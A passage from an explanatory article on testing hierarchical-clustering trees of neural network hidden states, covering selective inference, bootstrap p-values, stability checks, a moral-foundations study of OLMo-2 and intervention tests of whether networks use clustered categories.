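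The result also depended on the clustering method. With *k*-means, emotions from the same family shared clusters more often than other emotions did in every setting tested. With average linkage and cosine distance, on a smaller sample, this held in 35 to 93 per cent of settings, depending on the model. An analyst who drew a single average-linkage tree could have concluded that the families were absent.

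### What to run beside the tree

The easiest check is to look at the **distance matrix**, drawn as a grid of squares that get darker as items get closer. Nested groups appear as dark blocks inside larger, paler blocks. The eight points on the circle produce a dark band along the diagonal, and the two corners off the diagonal are also dark because point 8 is next to point 1. Plotting programs often sort the rows to match the order of the dendrogram's leaves, which makes almost any data look blocky. An independent order, such as calendar order, is better if there is one.

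**Principal components** show properties that cut across each other. In the example with the mouse and the truck, one component is kind and the other is size. Doubling the size coordinate changes which component comes first, but both remain visible. The analyst should look beyond the first two components, because the circle of weekdays was in the second and third. A plot of the top few can still miss a distinction such as that between fear and sadness in the calculation, which would be in the eleventh component.

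**Multidimensional scaling** needs only the table of distances. It places the items on a page, or in a few dimensions, so that the plotted distances match the originals as closely as possible. It would draw the eight points as a circle, but it can flatten more complicated shapes. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, placed 1,000 points on the surface of a doughnut and flattened them into a ring. The distances before and after flattening had a rank correlation of 0.986, although flattening removed the doughnut's second loop, the one around the tube.

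They recommend *persistent homology*, which links all points within a growing distance of each other and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Its record of clusters is equivalent to single linkage, but it also records loops, which no dendrogram contains. For the eight points, a loop appears at a distance of 0.77 and lasts until 1.85, while loops caused by noise tend to vanish quickly. The results get more reliable as the number of points grows, so the method suits thousands of tokens better than seven weekday centroids.

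In an **additive tree**, the distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches, and the leaves needn't all be equally far from a root. This requirement is much looser than the ultrametric inequality. For the sparrow, eagle, bat, mouse and dog, an additive tree can reproduce nine of the ten distances exactly, and only the distance between the eagle and the bat is wrong, at 6 instead of 4. The bat's branch starts near the middle of the long path between the two birds and the other two mammals, so the analyst no longer has to group the bat with one pair or the other.

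Additive trees can't represent a circle accurately either. Any four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For each division, add the distances within the two pairs. If an additive tree fits, the two largest of the three sums are equal. For points 1, 3, 5 and 7 on the circle, the sums are 4, 2.83 and 2.83. The two largest differ, so no additive tree can reproduce the distances.

In 2008, the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a way to **compare structural forms** directly, including partitions, chains, rings, trees and grids. For data *D*, they score a particular structure *S* of form *F* by

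*P*(*S*, *F* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *S*) · *P*(*S* | *F*) · *P*(*F*)

The first factor measures how well the structure explains the data, and the other two are prior probabilities, which can favor simpler structures. The best ring can then be compared with the best tree on the same scale. This is the most direct test of whether a tree is the right diagram, but it can only choose among the forms on the list.

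**Linear probes** can test for each property separately, regardless of which one the tree splits on first. When hidden states have thousands of entries and there are fewer examples than that, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. A probe also needs labels, so it can't reveal a category that nobody has thought of.

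## How can a real split be told from noise and from the analyst's own labels?

Hierarchical clustering produces a tidy tree even from random points. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution, clustered them with average linkage and cut the tree into three groups. The groups had clearly different centroids. A tree of hidden states could likewise have a clear top split even if the states form no real clusters.

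Testing whether a split's two branches differ seems a natural way to check it. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really the same. The assumption that they are the same is the *null hypothesis*, and researchers usually reject it when p is below 0.05.

A standard test for a difference in means gives far too many false positives when the clustering has chosen the groups. For example, if 100 points are drawn from a single normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the clustering splits them near the middle, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the centroids are 1.6 apart. For two groups of 50 fixed in advance, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The observed difference is eight times that, which gives a p-value of about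 10⁻¹⁵ even though the points are pure noise. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) reports simulations in which a test of this kind rejected a true null hypothesis 85 to 100 per cent of the time.

Gao and colleagues also show that splitting the data doesn't help. Suppose the analyst clusters 50 of the points and assigns the other 50 to the nearer cluster. The assigned points above 0 again average 0.8 and those below 0 average −0.8, because the assignment used the same values that the test compares.

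### Correcting for the clustering

*Selective inference* accounts for the choice of clusters. Gao and colleagues consider only datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. Their p-value is the share of those datasets in which noise alone puts the centroids at least as far apart as in the real data.

To compute it, they slide the two clusters along the line between their centroids and rerun the clustering at each distance. In their example, the centroids are 4 apart, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upward. Shorter distances could never have led to this test, so they don't count. Suppose that noise would put the centroids of two clusters fixed in advance at least *t* apart with probability exp(−*t*²/2). The two p-values are then:

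- Ordinary: exp(−4²/2) ≈ 0.0003
- Selective: exp(−4²/2) / exp(−2.8²/2) ≈ 0.017

If the clusters survived only at distances above 3.8, the selective p-value would be 0.46.

Gao and colleagues tried both tests on penguins, clustered by bill and flipper length, and on blood cells, clustered by gene activity:

| Clusters compared | Ordinary p | Selective p |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of one penguin species | 0.004 | 0.59 |
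| Two penguin species | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Another pair of penguin species | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.07 |
| Three clusters of one cell type | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Three cell types | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻²⁷ |

The selective test gave no false positives here, but it missed real differences. Three of the five pairs of clusters from different penguin species had selective p-values above 0.05, even though they look far apart in a plot. Their centroids were only slightly farther apart than the minimum distance at which the algorithm would still have found those clusters. A large selective p-value is therefore weak evidence against a split.

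The test is hard to apply to embeddings. It assumes independent, normally distributed vectors with a known variance, but hidden states from the same sentence are not independent, and a few coordinates can hold much of the variance. If the analyst estimates the variance from the clustered data, any real gap between clusters inflates the estimate and makes the gap harder to detect. For complete linkage, the analyst also has to approximate the p-value by random sampling.

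Chen and Gao's newer test doesn't require the analyst to know how the coordinates vary. It does need more items in the two clusters than there are coordinates in each vector, so hidden states with 2,048 coordinates would require more than 2,048 tokens. The test can't be used on a tree of ten class centroids unless the analyst first reduces the vectors to a few dimensions.

*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) makes the clustering slightly random in order to compute a p-value for every merge, under any linkage. The algorithm picks each merge with probability proportional to exp(−*d*/τ), where *d* is the distance between the two clusters and τ is a small fraction of the average distance at that step. In the complete-linkage tree of five animals, the bat could join the mouse and dog at 6 or the birds at 7, and the birds could join the mouse and dog at 10.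 If τ is 0.1 times the average distance, these merges have probabilities of 78, 21 and 0.4 per cent. Because the probabilities are known, the analyst can correct exactly for the choice of merge. In simulations, the method detected more real differences than earlier selective tests, but it assumes equal variance in every direction, which embeddings often lack.

### Resampling the features

The R package *pvclust* estimates how well the data support each branch of a tree. It works by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new sample at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed:

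1. Draw as many features as the data have, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and rebuild the tree.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often exactly the same branch appears. This share is the *bootstrap probability* (BP).
3. Do the same with smaller and larger samples of features, and use the change in BP to compute a corrected value, called *approximately unbiased* (AU).

The correction uses two fitted numbers. One, *v*, measures how far the data are from the point where the branch would disappear, and the other, *c*, allows for the curvature of that boundary. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

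BP = Φ(−*v* − *c*) and AU = Φ(*c* − *v*)

An AU above 0.95 rejects the null hypothesis that the branch does not exist. AU can differ greatly from the share of resampled trees that contain the branch. *An R package for hierarchical clustering with p-values*, by Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira, gives an example from lung tissue samples in which a branch with *v* = 0.667 and *c* = 1.172 appeared in only 3 per cent of the resampled trees but has an AU of 0.69.

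AU values can also be very imprecise when there are too few resamples. With 1,000 resamples, another branch had an AU of 0.795 and a standard error of 0.733, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use. With 10,000 resamples, its AU was 0.99996. Suzuki and colleagues recommend 1,000 for a trial run and 10,000 for the final result.

AU also does not correct for the analyst choosing to test a branch because it appeared in the tree. *Selective inference for the problem of regions via multiscale bootstrap* (2017) introduces a further correction for this, and the version of the package described in *pvclust* (Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira, 2019) reports the result in a column labeled SI.

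For a tree of embeddings, the features are the entries of the vectors. These aren't a random sample from a larger set, so a high AU mainly shows that the branch doesn't depend on a few of them. A resample of *n* entries misses any given entry with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent, so a branch that depends on one dominant coordinate would disappear in roughly that share of trees. Resampling can't test the root, because the root contains every item in every tree.

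### Testing splits from the root down

Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test the splits themselves. Their null hypothesis is that all the items below a split come from a single normal distribution. The program estimates that distribution from the items, simulates 1,000 datasets of the same size and clusters each one with the same method. It then compares the real split with the simulated ones, using either the merge height or the *cluster index*:

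CI = (squared distances to the two branches' own centroids) / (squared distances to the overall centroid)

A low index means the two branches are tight. The simulation is essential because noise also gives a low index. If points on a line are drawn from one normal distribution and split in the middle, the index is about 0.36, so the split accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation.

Testing starts at the root and moves down only from splits that pass. Half of a normal distribution isn't normal, so a test below a false split could easily give a significant but meaningless result. To limit false alarms over the whole tree, the cutoff also shrinks with the size of the branch:

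α* = α (*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

for a branch with *m* of the *N* items. In a tree of 40 speakers with α = 0.05, a split within a branch of 14 would need a p-value below 0.017.

Kimes and colleagues applied their method to 300 tumors from three kinds of cancer. Only the top two splits were significant, and they separated the three cancers with nine tumors misplaced. In simulations with three groups along a line in 1,000 dimensions, the best version of their method found exactly three groups in all 100 runs at a spacing of 12, while *pvclust* did so in none. At a spacing of 20, their method found exactly three groups in 99 runs and *pvclust* in 13. The comparison favors their method because it assumes normally distributed groups, and the simulated groups were normally distributed.

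A significant result shows only that the items don't fit a single normal distribution. Items arranged in a ring, such as months, don't fit one either, so a false boundary between them could test as significant. The method is conservative in high dimensions. In 600 datasets of 1,000-dimensional noise, it gave no false positives, although a cutoff of 0.05 should give about 30. Its simulations used a minimum branch size of ten, which would leave only the root to test in a tree of ten classes. Its usual shortcut for simulating data requires a distance that doesn't change when every vector shifts by the same amount, which excludes cosine distance.

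### Does the split come back?

Stability checks need fewer assumptions. The analyst changes something that shouldn't matter, rebuilds the tree and counts how often each split returns.

| What to vary | If the split often disappears |
|---|---|
| Sentences or photographs behind each centroid | The centroids rest on too few examples |
| Items in the tree | The split depends on which items the analyst chose |
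| Random seed used in training | It may be an accident of one training run |
| Linkage and distance | It may be a product of the clustering method |

Large changes to the tree are common. *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (2012) cites proofs that small changes to the data can produce very different trees under average and complete linkage. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) shows how a few misleading similarities can do this. In its example, each item about algorithms very closely matches one item about squash, and items on other computing topics match items on other sports in the same way. Single, average and complete linkage all merge these pairs first, so no later merge can separate computing from sports. Sentences written from the same template could have this effect in a language model.

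It is best to report how often each split returns, as a separate percentage for each kind of change, because an overall average could hide that a split depends entirely on the linkage. Requiring an exact match is too strict for large branches. If each of 40 items independently has a 1 per cent chance of landing on the wrong side, the top split returns intact only 67 per cent of the time. It is therefore useful to also report the share of pairs of items that stay on the same side.

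An analyst can measure the same items in a network again, which biologists often can't do with theirs. The analyst can build one tree of word centroids from half of the sentences and another from the rest. If the top splits differ, the centroids are too noisy to support either split. If they agree, the words' positions are reliable, but there may still be no gap between the groups. For example, fifty words spread evenly along a line could split at the same place every time, given enough sentences.

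A stable split can also reflect something uninteresting. If half the words in a tree have a leading space, a split caused by the spaces will appear however the sentences are resampled. A stable method doesn't necessarily produce good clusters either. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) deleted points from datasets and measured how much the clusters changed. Single linkage was among the most stable methods in some tests, but its clusters were much looser than the other methods' clusters.

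### The choice of items

The top split depends partly on which items the analyst includes. The earlier example with a mouse (0, 0), an elephant (0, 2), a scooter (3, 0) and a truck (3, 2), where the coordinates stand for kind and size, splits into animals and vehicles. If the analyst adds a blue whale at (0, 7) and a cruise ship at (3, 7), the top split changes from kind to size, even though the original vectors stay the same. Under complete linkage, the whale and ship merge at distance 3, the original four items form one cluster at 3.6, and the root separates these two groups. Single, average and Ward linkage give the same top split.

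According to *Weighted Clustering* (2011), giving some items more weight, which is much like adding copies of them, can change a Ward tree but not a single- or complete-linkage tree. If a word list has ten near-synonyms for "dog" and one word for "fish", that imbalance could therefore affect the upper branches of a Ward tree.

A list drawn at random from a defined population, such as the 500 most frequent nouns, is easier to defend than 20 words chosen by hand. With a handpicked list, the analyst can drop each item in turn and report how often the top split changes.

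### Scoring a tree against a human taxonomy

Adjusted mutual information, used earlier to compare image models with human categories, needs a flat grouping, so the analyst has to cut the tree first. *Dendrogram purity* uses the whole tree. For every pair of items with the same label, the analyst finds the smallest branch that contains both and computes the share of that branch's items with that label. The purity is the average of these shares.

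In the complete-linkage tree of the five animals, the birds form one branch and the mammals the other, so both scores are 1. Single linkage puts the bat with the birds. Purity is still 1 for the pair of birds and for the mouse and dog, but the bat joins each of the other mammals only at the root. Three of the five animals there are mammals, so purity for those two pairs is 0.6. The average purity is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.8. Cutting the same tree into two groups gives an AMI of only 0.25, so how large the error looks depends on the score.

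Purity is not corrected for chance, so even a random tree scores well above 0. To account for this, the analyst can run a *permutation test*, repeatedly shuffling the labels among the leaves and recomputing the score. The p-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as well as the real one.

This test is limited on small trees. There are only ten ways to label two of the five animals as birds, and only the correct labels give the complete-linkage tree a purity of 1, so its p-value is 1/10. With so few animals, even a perfect match with zoology cannot be statistically significant.

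### Six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has the same limit. It compares a tree with Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into six foundations and predicts that they form two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups.

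The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model with 16 layers. For each of the six moral foundations, the dataset had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length and topic. At every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe per foundation on 32 of the pairs, using hidden states averaged over each sentence. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on the held-out pairs. The study then clustered the six probe directions with Ward linkage and cosine distance.

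The predicted groups didn't appear at any layer. Nor did they appear in the larger OLMo-2 7B or in OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its parts. These are the cosines between the directions at layer 7 of the main model:

| | fairness | liberty | loyalty | authority | sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| fairness | | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
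| liberty | | | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| loyalty | | | | 0.329 | 0.242 |
| authority | | | | | 0.298 |

Loyalty and authority merge first, and then liberty joins them. Care merges with fairness next, and then sanctity joins the group of loyalty, authority and liberty. The root separates care and fairness from the other four. Using Ward linkage with cosine distance is questionable, but complete linkage gives the same tree here.

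The study also ran a permutation test on the average cosine within the two predicted groups minus the average between them. At layer 7, this difference is 0.265 − 0.260 = 0.005. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the predicted split has the fourth-largest difference, so p = 4/10. The largest difference, 0.030, comes from grouping care, fairness and loyalty against the other three.

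Across the 16 layers, p ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Even if the predicted split had ranked first, p would have been 0.10, so this test could not have rejected chance at the 0.05 level. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and treats the result as a lack of evidence for the two groups, not as proof that they are absent. Eight foundations in two groups of four would give 35 possible splits and a minimum p of 0.03.

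An analyst who cares only about these six foundations can avoid the minimum of 0.10 by resampling the sentence pairs and retraining the probes, which would give a confidence interval for the difference of 0.005. The study did resample the pairs to check individual directions. It counted a direction as stable if the retrained versions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original, and nearly all directions passed from layer 6 upward. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a stable tree, because a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, while the choice at layer 7 between merging care with fairness and merging sanctity with the loyalty cluster depended on a difference of about 0.02 between cosines.

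A separate analysis clustered OLMo-2 7B's hidden states for the moral sentences without using the labels. Its best AMI with the six foundations was 0.032. If the clustering had found the two predicted groups exactly, the AMI would have been about 0.39, since two clusters can't distinguish six labels. The main clusters therefore followed neither the foundations nor the two groups.

### The care–sanctity pair

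Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, the most consistent pattern in the moral trees. The pair was also the most stable feature in OLMoE. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. The pattern persisted with different ways of generating the neutral sentences.

The evidence for a special link is weak. Dividing six items at random into two groups of three puts any given pair together 40 per cent of the time, or at about six layers in 16. For groups of two and four, the figure is 47 per cent. Neighboring layers also resemble each other, so the 16 layers aren't 16 independent tests, and the pair was singled out from 15 possible pairs only after the analysis.

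The cosine similarities don't indicate a special link between care and sanctity either. In all three layers for which the study reports every cosine, the two are less similar than the average pair (at layer 7, for example, 0.229 against an average of 0.262). Clustering can join two directions because both are far from everything else.

Leaving out one foundation, liberty, changes the dendrogram at layer 7. Loyalty and authority still merge first, but fairness then joins them at a cosine of 0.292. Care, previously paired with fairness, now merges with sanctity at 0.229. The top split now separates care and sanctity from fairness, loyalty and authority under both complete and Ward linkage.

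Liberty is a later addition to the theory, so an analyst could reasonably have included it or left it out. Leaving it out broke up the pair of care and fairness. An analyst who saw only the six-item tree might have reported that it recovered the theory's two groups except for liberty, but then removing liberty should have produced a perfect match.

### Names chosen afterward

Care and sanctity could be grouped under the name "the body" as well as "protection". Care often involves injury to the body and sanctity often involves its contamination, whereas fairness, loyalty and authority concern relations between people. Nothing in the tree favors either name. Elman's "large animals" and the automatic label "avifaunal" were doubtful in similar ways. A name also tends to suggest more than the vectors contain, since readers who see "protection" may assume the model has that concept.

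Allowing exceptions makes a match much easier to find. Six items can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. A label that divides them three against three matches one of these splits exactly, but it fits seven if the analyst accepts one exception. Five different labels of this kind would fit about 20 of the 31 splits on average, so a researcher who knows five theories of morality would probably find one that fits a random tree.

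The most direct remedy is for the analyst to write down the prediction before building the tree, including the items, layer, distance, linkage, expected split and number of exceptions allowed. The analyst should also record the smallest p-value the test could give. Doing so would have revealed the problem with six foundations before any probe was trained. If the analyst plans to look at all 16 layers, the written prediction should include how the results will be combined.

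When there is no prediction to test, an analyst can have someone name a mixture of actual branches and comparison groups without knowing which is which. The comparison groups can be random groups of the same size or branches from an untrained network. If they get convincing names about as often as the actual branches, the names are no evidence of learned categories. A second person can then try to sort the items into their groups using only the names. Dalvi and colleagues did not compare their annotators' verdicts on BERT's clusters with verdicts on either kind of comparison group.

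The strongest check on branch names is to test them on held-out words. The analyst builds and names the tree using some of the words, then predicts from the names alone which branch each remaining word will join. Splitting the data failed for the points on a line because their positions determined their groups. Here the analyst groups each new word by its meaning before looking at its vector, so an ordinary test is valid. With eight new words, randomly assigning four to each branch would place all of them correctly with a probability of 1 in 70.

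## Does the network use the categories that the tree shows?

A branch can be real, stable and sensibly named even if the network doesn't use the category it shows. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working definition of representation that many neuroscientists use. Under this definition, a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably read that thing from the pattern, and if changing the pattern changes behavior in the expected way. A dendrogram is evidence only for the first condition.

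In the last hidden layer, large, tidy clusters can shape the tree without affecting the network's outputs. Suppose that a hidden state has 100 numbers and the network computes two outputs from it, each a weighted sum. The two lists of weights define two directions in the space, and a change at right angles to both does not change the outputs. The differences between clusters can lie entirely in the other 98 dimensions. In earlier layers, more directions can affect the outputs, because several layers of processing still follow.

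### A perfect recognizer without matching clusters

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained Elman's kind of network on a task with a known correct mechanism. The network had to predict the next letter in strings generated by a *finite-state grammar*, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows labeled with letters. Following the arrows from start to end and writing down their letters gives a string such as TXS or PTVV. Each of the five letters is on two arrows, and different letters can follow depending on the arrow, so the network has to keep track of which node it has reached.

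The network had three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings. The researchers tested it on 70,000 random strings, about 0.3 per cent of them grammatical, and counted a string as accepted if the network had predicted each of its letters as a possible next letter. It accepted all the grammatical strings and no others. In the tree of its hidden states, each cluster corresponded to a node of the grammar, regardless of the last letter, which is a very close match between the tree and the mechanism.

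The match did not hold in a larger network. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, report that a network with 15 hidden units also became a perfect recognizer, but only two of the nodes had a single cluster each. The hidden states for three other nodes were divided according to which arrow had led to the node, although this makes no difference to what can come next. They call the close match in the small network "rather the exception than the rule". A network with three hidden units has little capacity to represent the same node in several ways, and sometimes too little to separate different nodes. Some three-unit networks gave nearly identical hidden states to two nodes that allow the same next letters, and then confused the first occurrence of a letter with the second.

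An analyst who saw only the tree of the larger network could wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned the grammar. Two hidden states play the same role if the network makes the same predictions from both, whatever letters follow, even if the states are far apart. To test this, the analyst can start the network from each saved hidden state, feed it the same sequences of letters and cluster the states by its predictions. The redundant clusters for one node of the grammar should then merge.

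### Splits that matter and splits that don't

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also trained a 15-unit network on strings of at most eight letters, so that the correct prediction sometimes depended on the length of the string so far. After "tssxxv", the next letter can be P or V, and the network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After "tsssxxv", only V fits within the limit, and the activations were 0.02 and 0.97. The hidden states for the V that ends both of these sequences were grouped by the path that led to it, and the network needed that information to predict the next letter.

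The hidden states for the grammar's other V also split by path. That V always ends the string, and the network always predicted the end with full confidence, so the split did not affect its prediction, although the two splits look alike in the tree.

A low split can also carry the most important information. In another grammar, each string starts with T or P, continues with a clause that can be the same in both cases, and ends with the letter it started with. The researchers counted a hit if the correct final letter got at least 60 per cent of the combined activation of T and P. The network scored 75 per cent hits after training on clauses with the same statistics in T strings and P strings. When the probability of one arrow differed slightly between the two sets of training clauses, it scored 100 per cent, even on test strings without that difference.

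Hidden states from inside the clause clustered mainly by position in the clause. The opening letter made only a slight difference, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call "shading", so the vectors for the same position after T and after P were very similar. Cutting the tree above the small splits between these vectors would discard the information that determines the final letter.

### Large distances need not mark what matters

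*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) measures how much of a network's representation each feature takes up when the features are equally important for its output. One network received 32 zeros and ones and had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It got both right on every new example.

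In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Suppose that the figures are exactly 50 and 5, that each feature is present half the time, and that the remaining 45 per cent is unrelated to either. With the total variance set to 1, the typical distances are:

| Two hidden states that differ in | Typical distance |
|---|---|
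| neither feature | 0.95 |
| the hard feature only | 1.05 |
| the easy feature only | 1.70 |

A tree of single hidden states would split on the easy feature and probably not show the hard one, although half of the network's task depends on the hard feature. A tree of centroids for the four combinations would show both features, but the split for the easy feature would be more than three times as high.

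The researchers confirmed that the network uses both features. For each feature, they computed the difference between the average hidden states with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Shifting the hidden states along the easy direction flipped the network's answer about the easy feature for every example and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Shifting them along the hard direction did the reverse, except when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took a much smaller shift than flipping the easy ones, so the height of a split is a poor guide to how strongly the network's output depends on it.

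Learning order explains part of the bias. The network learns easy features first, and they keep their advantage. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the bias seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which spreads the feature's variance over several patterns. In the network that learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished when the analysis counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs.

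Rarer features also explained less variance, partly because the variance a feature explains depends on how often it occurs. If two groups of hidden states are a fixed distance apart, a feature present in 10 per cent of examples explains only 36 per cent as much variance as one present in half of them (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5). Its rarity wouldn't lower its split in a tree of centroids.

The bias isn't universal. In a ResNet shown pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more of the variance than color, although color was easier and the network learned it first. In transformers that answered questions about sentences, features with many possible answers, such as which noun was the subject, accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. A tree of those hidden states might group sentences by subject noun and barely show grammatical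 number.

In principle, a network could use a feature that leaves no readable trace in the distances. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that only someone with the key can read. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason trained networks use more readable formats. Even so, a missing branch doesn't prove that the network lacks the category.

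### The same distances from a single pixel

A tree can also show the expected categories when the network relies on something else entirely. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) criticized a method that compares two systems by correlating their tables of distances. Hierarchical clustering uses the same kind of table as input, so the criticism also applies to dendrograms.

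In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects, and artificial objects. They added one pixel to each picture, and its position indicated the category. The positions followed the hierarchy, with the pixels for living things close together and those for objects farther away. The networks classified new pictures almost perfectly with the pixel but failed without it, so they had learned little about faces or animals.

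The distances between their hidden states nevertheless matched those in human visual cortex as closely as those of an ordinarily trained network did. When the researchers placed the pixels at random, the match was significantly worse. A dendrogram of the hierarchical version would probably separate living things from objects, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect that the network was using the pixel.

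Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences of this kind are likely, but their experiments establish only that they are possible. The researchers planted the pixel themselves, and they acknowledge that their results do not show whether similar cues explain published matches between networks and brains. The worry is still reasonable, because real categories share backgrounds, colors and textures in a roughly hierarchical way. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, likewise argues that similar distances do not show whether the network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

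### What would count as evidence of use?

If a network uses the category that a branch shows, it should tend to mistake members of that branch for one another. NETtalk's vowel errors followed groups much like those in its tree, but English spelling could have produced both the errors and the tree's groups. Individual inputs allow a sharper test. The network should be more likely to label a bird photograph as a mammal when the photograph's hidden state is unusually close to those of mammals, even after allowing for how much the photograph itself resembles pictures of mammals.

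An analyst can also test whether new learning follows the tree. The analyst freezes the network, trains a small classifier on its hidden states to recognize an invented property of sparrows and eagles, and then tries the classifier on other animals. If it assigns the property to robins but not to bats, the hidden states support generalization along the bird branch. Accuracy on new inputs is less specific evidence. The network trained on short strings got 145 of 165 predictions right on strings absent from its training, but this doesn't show which of its clusters it needed.

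Large distances affect what new classifiers learn from a network's representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on their network's hidden states, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So a tall split may help predict what a later classifier will pick up, even if it poorly reflects what the network needs for its present task.

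Interventions are the strongest evidence because they change the hidden state and leave the input alone, but they have limits. Lampinen and colleagues point out that analysts usually use clustering, regression or principal components to choose which directions to test, so they don't test features these methods miss. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, which makes the tested one look like the only one.

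### Moving a sparrow among the mammals

Suppose that a language model's tree has a branch for birds and another for mammals. The analyst could test whether the model uses the split as follows:

1. Build the tree from half of the animal names and compute the centroids *b* of the birds and *m* of the mammals. Write down which answers should change and which should not.
2. Take a bird from the other half, such as the sparrow, and give the model a prompt about what covers a sparrow's body. At the chosen layer, replace the hidden state *h* for "sparrow" with *h* + α(*m* − *b*). With α = 1, this moves the average bird to the position of the average mammal.
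3. Let the later layers finish and measure the change in the odds of "fur" against "feathers". Repeat with smaller values of α, with the other birds, and with mammals moved the opposite way.

The result means little without comparisons:

| Change to the sparrow's hidden state | Expected result if the model uses the split |
|---|---|
| Toward the mammals | "Fur" gains on "feathers", but the plural is still "sparrows" |
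| Equally far in a random direction | Little change |
| Equally far along the difference between two mixed groups of animals | Little change |
| Toward the centroid of the ducks | The model is more likely to say that it swims, but "feathers" stays ahead |

The mixed groups are a harder test than the random direction. Most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably have very little effect, so almost any difference between real words might have a larger effect than a random one. The duck comparison tests the hierarchy itself, since a move within the birds should change finer facts but not broad ones. Park and colleagues' account of how a model might use a hierarchy predicts a similar separation of levels.

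Even if moving a vector from one branch's centroid to the other's changes the network's answer, only part of the difference between the centroids may be responsible. Suppose the birds' centroid is (0, 0), the mammals' is (10, 1), and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The move changes the answer, so the split appears to matter. But 99 per cent of the squared distance between the centroids comes from the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer and might reflect word frequency. Moving one coordinate at a time would reveal this. With real embeddings, the analyst can match the words for frequency and remove parts of the difference until the effect disappears.

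It also helps to erase the difference between the branches without moving anything from one to the other. If the model still answers "feathers" for sparrows and "fur" for mice, it has another way to find the answer, which the push merely overrode.

### A tree built from interventions

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues work in the reverse order, first finding which neurons produce each concept and then clustering the concepts by those neurons. Their method searches for a small set of neurons across the layers and attention heads, and an amount to add to each, that together make the model's text express the concept. On simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough.

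For the tree, they used sets of 256 neurons in Gemma-2 9B and kept 150 concepts that the method could reliably produce. The distance between the sets *A* and *B* for two concepts is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is one minus the number of shared neurons divided by the number of neurons in either set. They used average linkage and cut the tree with Langfelder and colleagues' method, which gave 26 clusters covering 135 concepts.

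Many of the clusters make sense. One contains reports, academic journals, data sets and medical studies, and another contains exclamations, commands and playful sounds. But the largest, with 14 concepts, is a jumble that includes cities, real estate, sentence-ending punctuation, and big data with hadron physics. Random groups would be a useful comparison here too.

A large part of the overlap is also common to most of the sets. Ernst and colleagues found 81 neurons that appear in more than 80 per cent of the sets, and suggest that these coordinate the expression of concepts in general. Two concepts that share only those 81 neurons are at a distance of 1 − 81/431 = 0.81. If they share another 50, the distance falls to 0.66.

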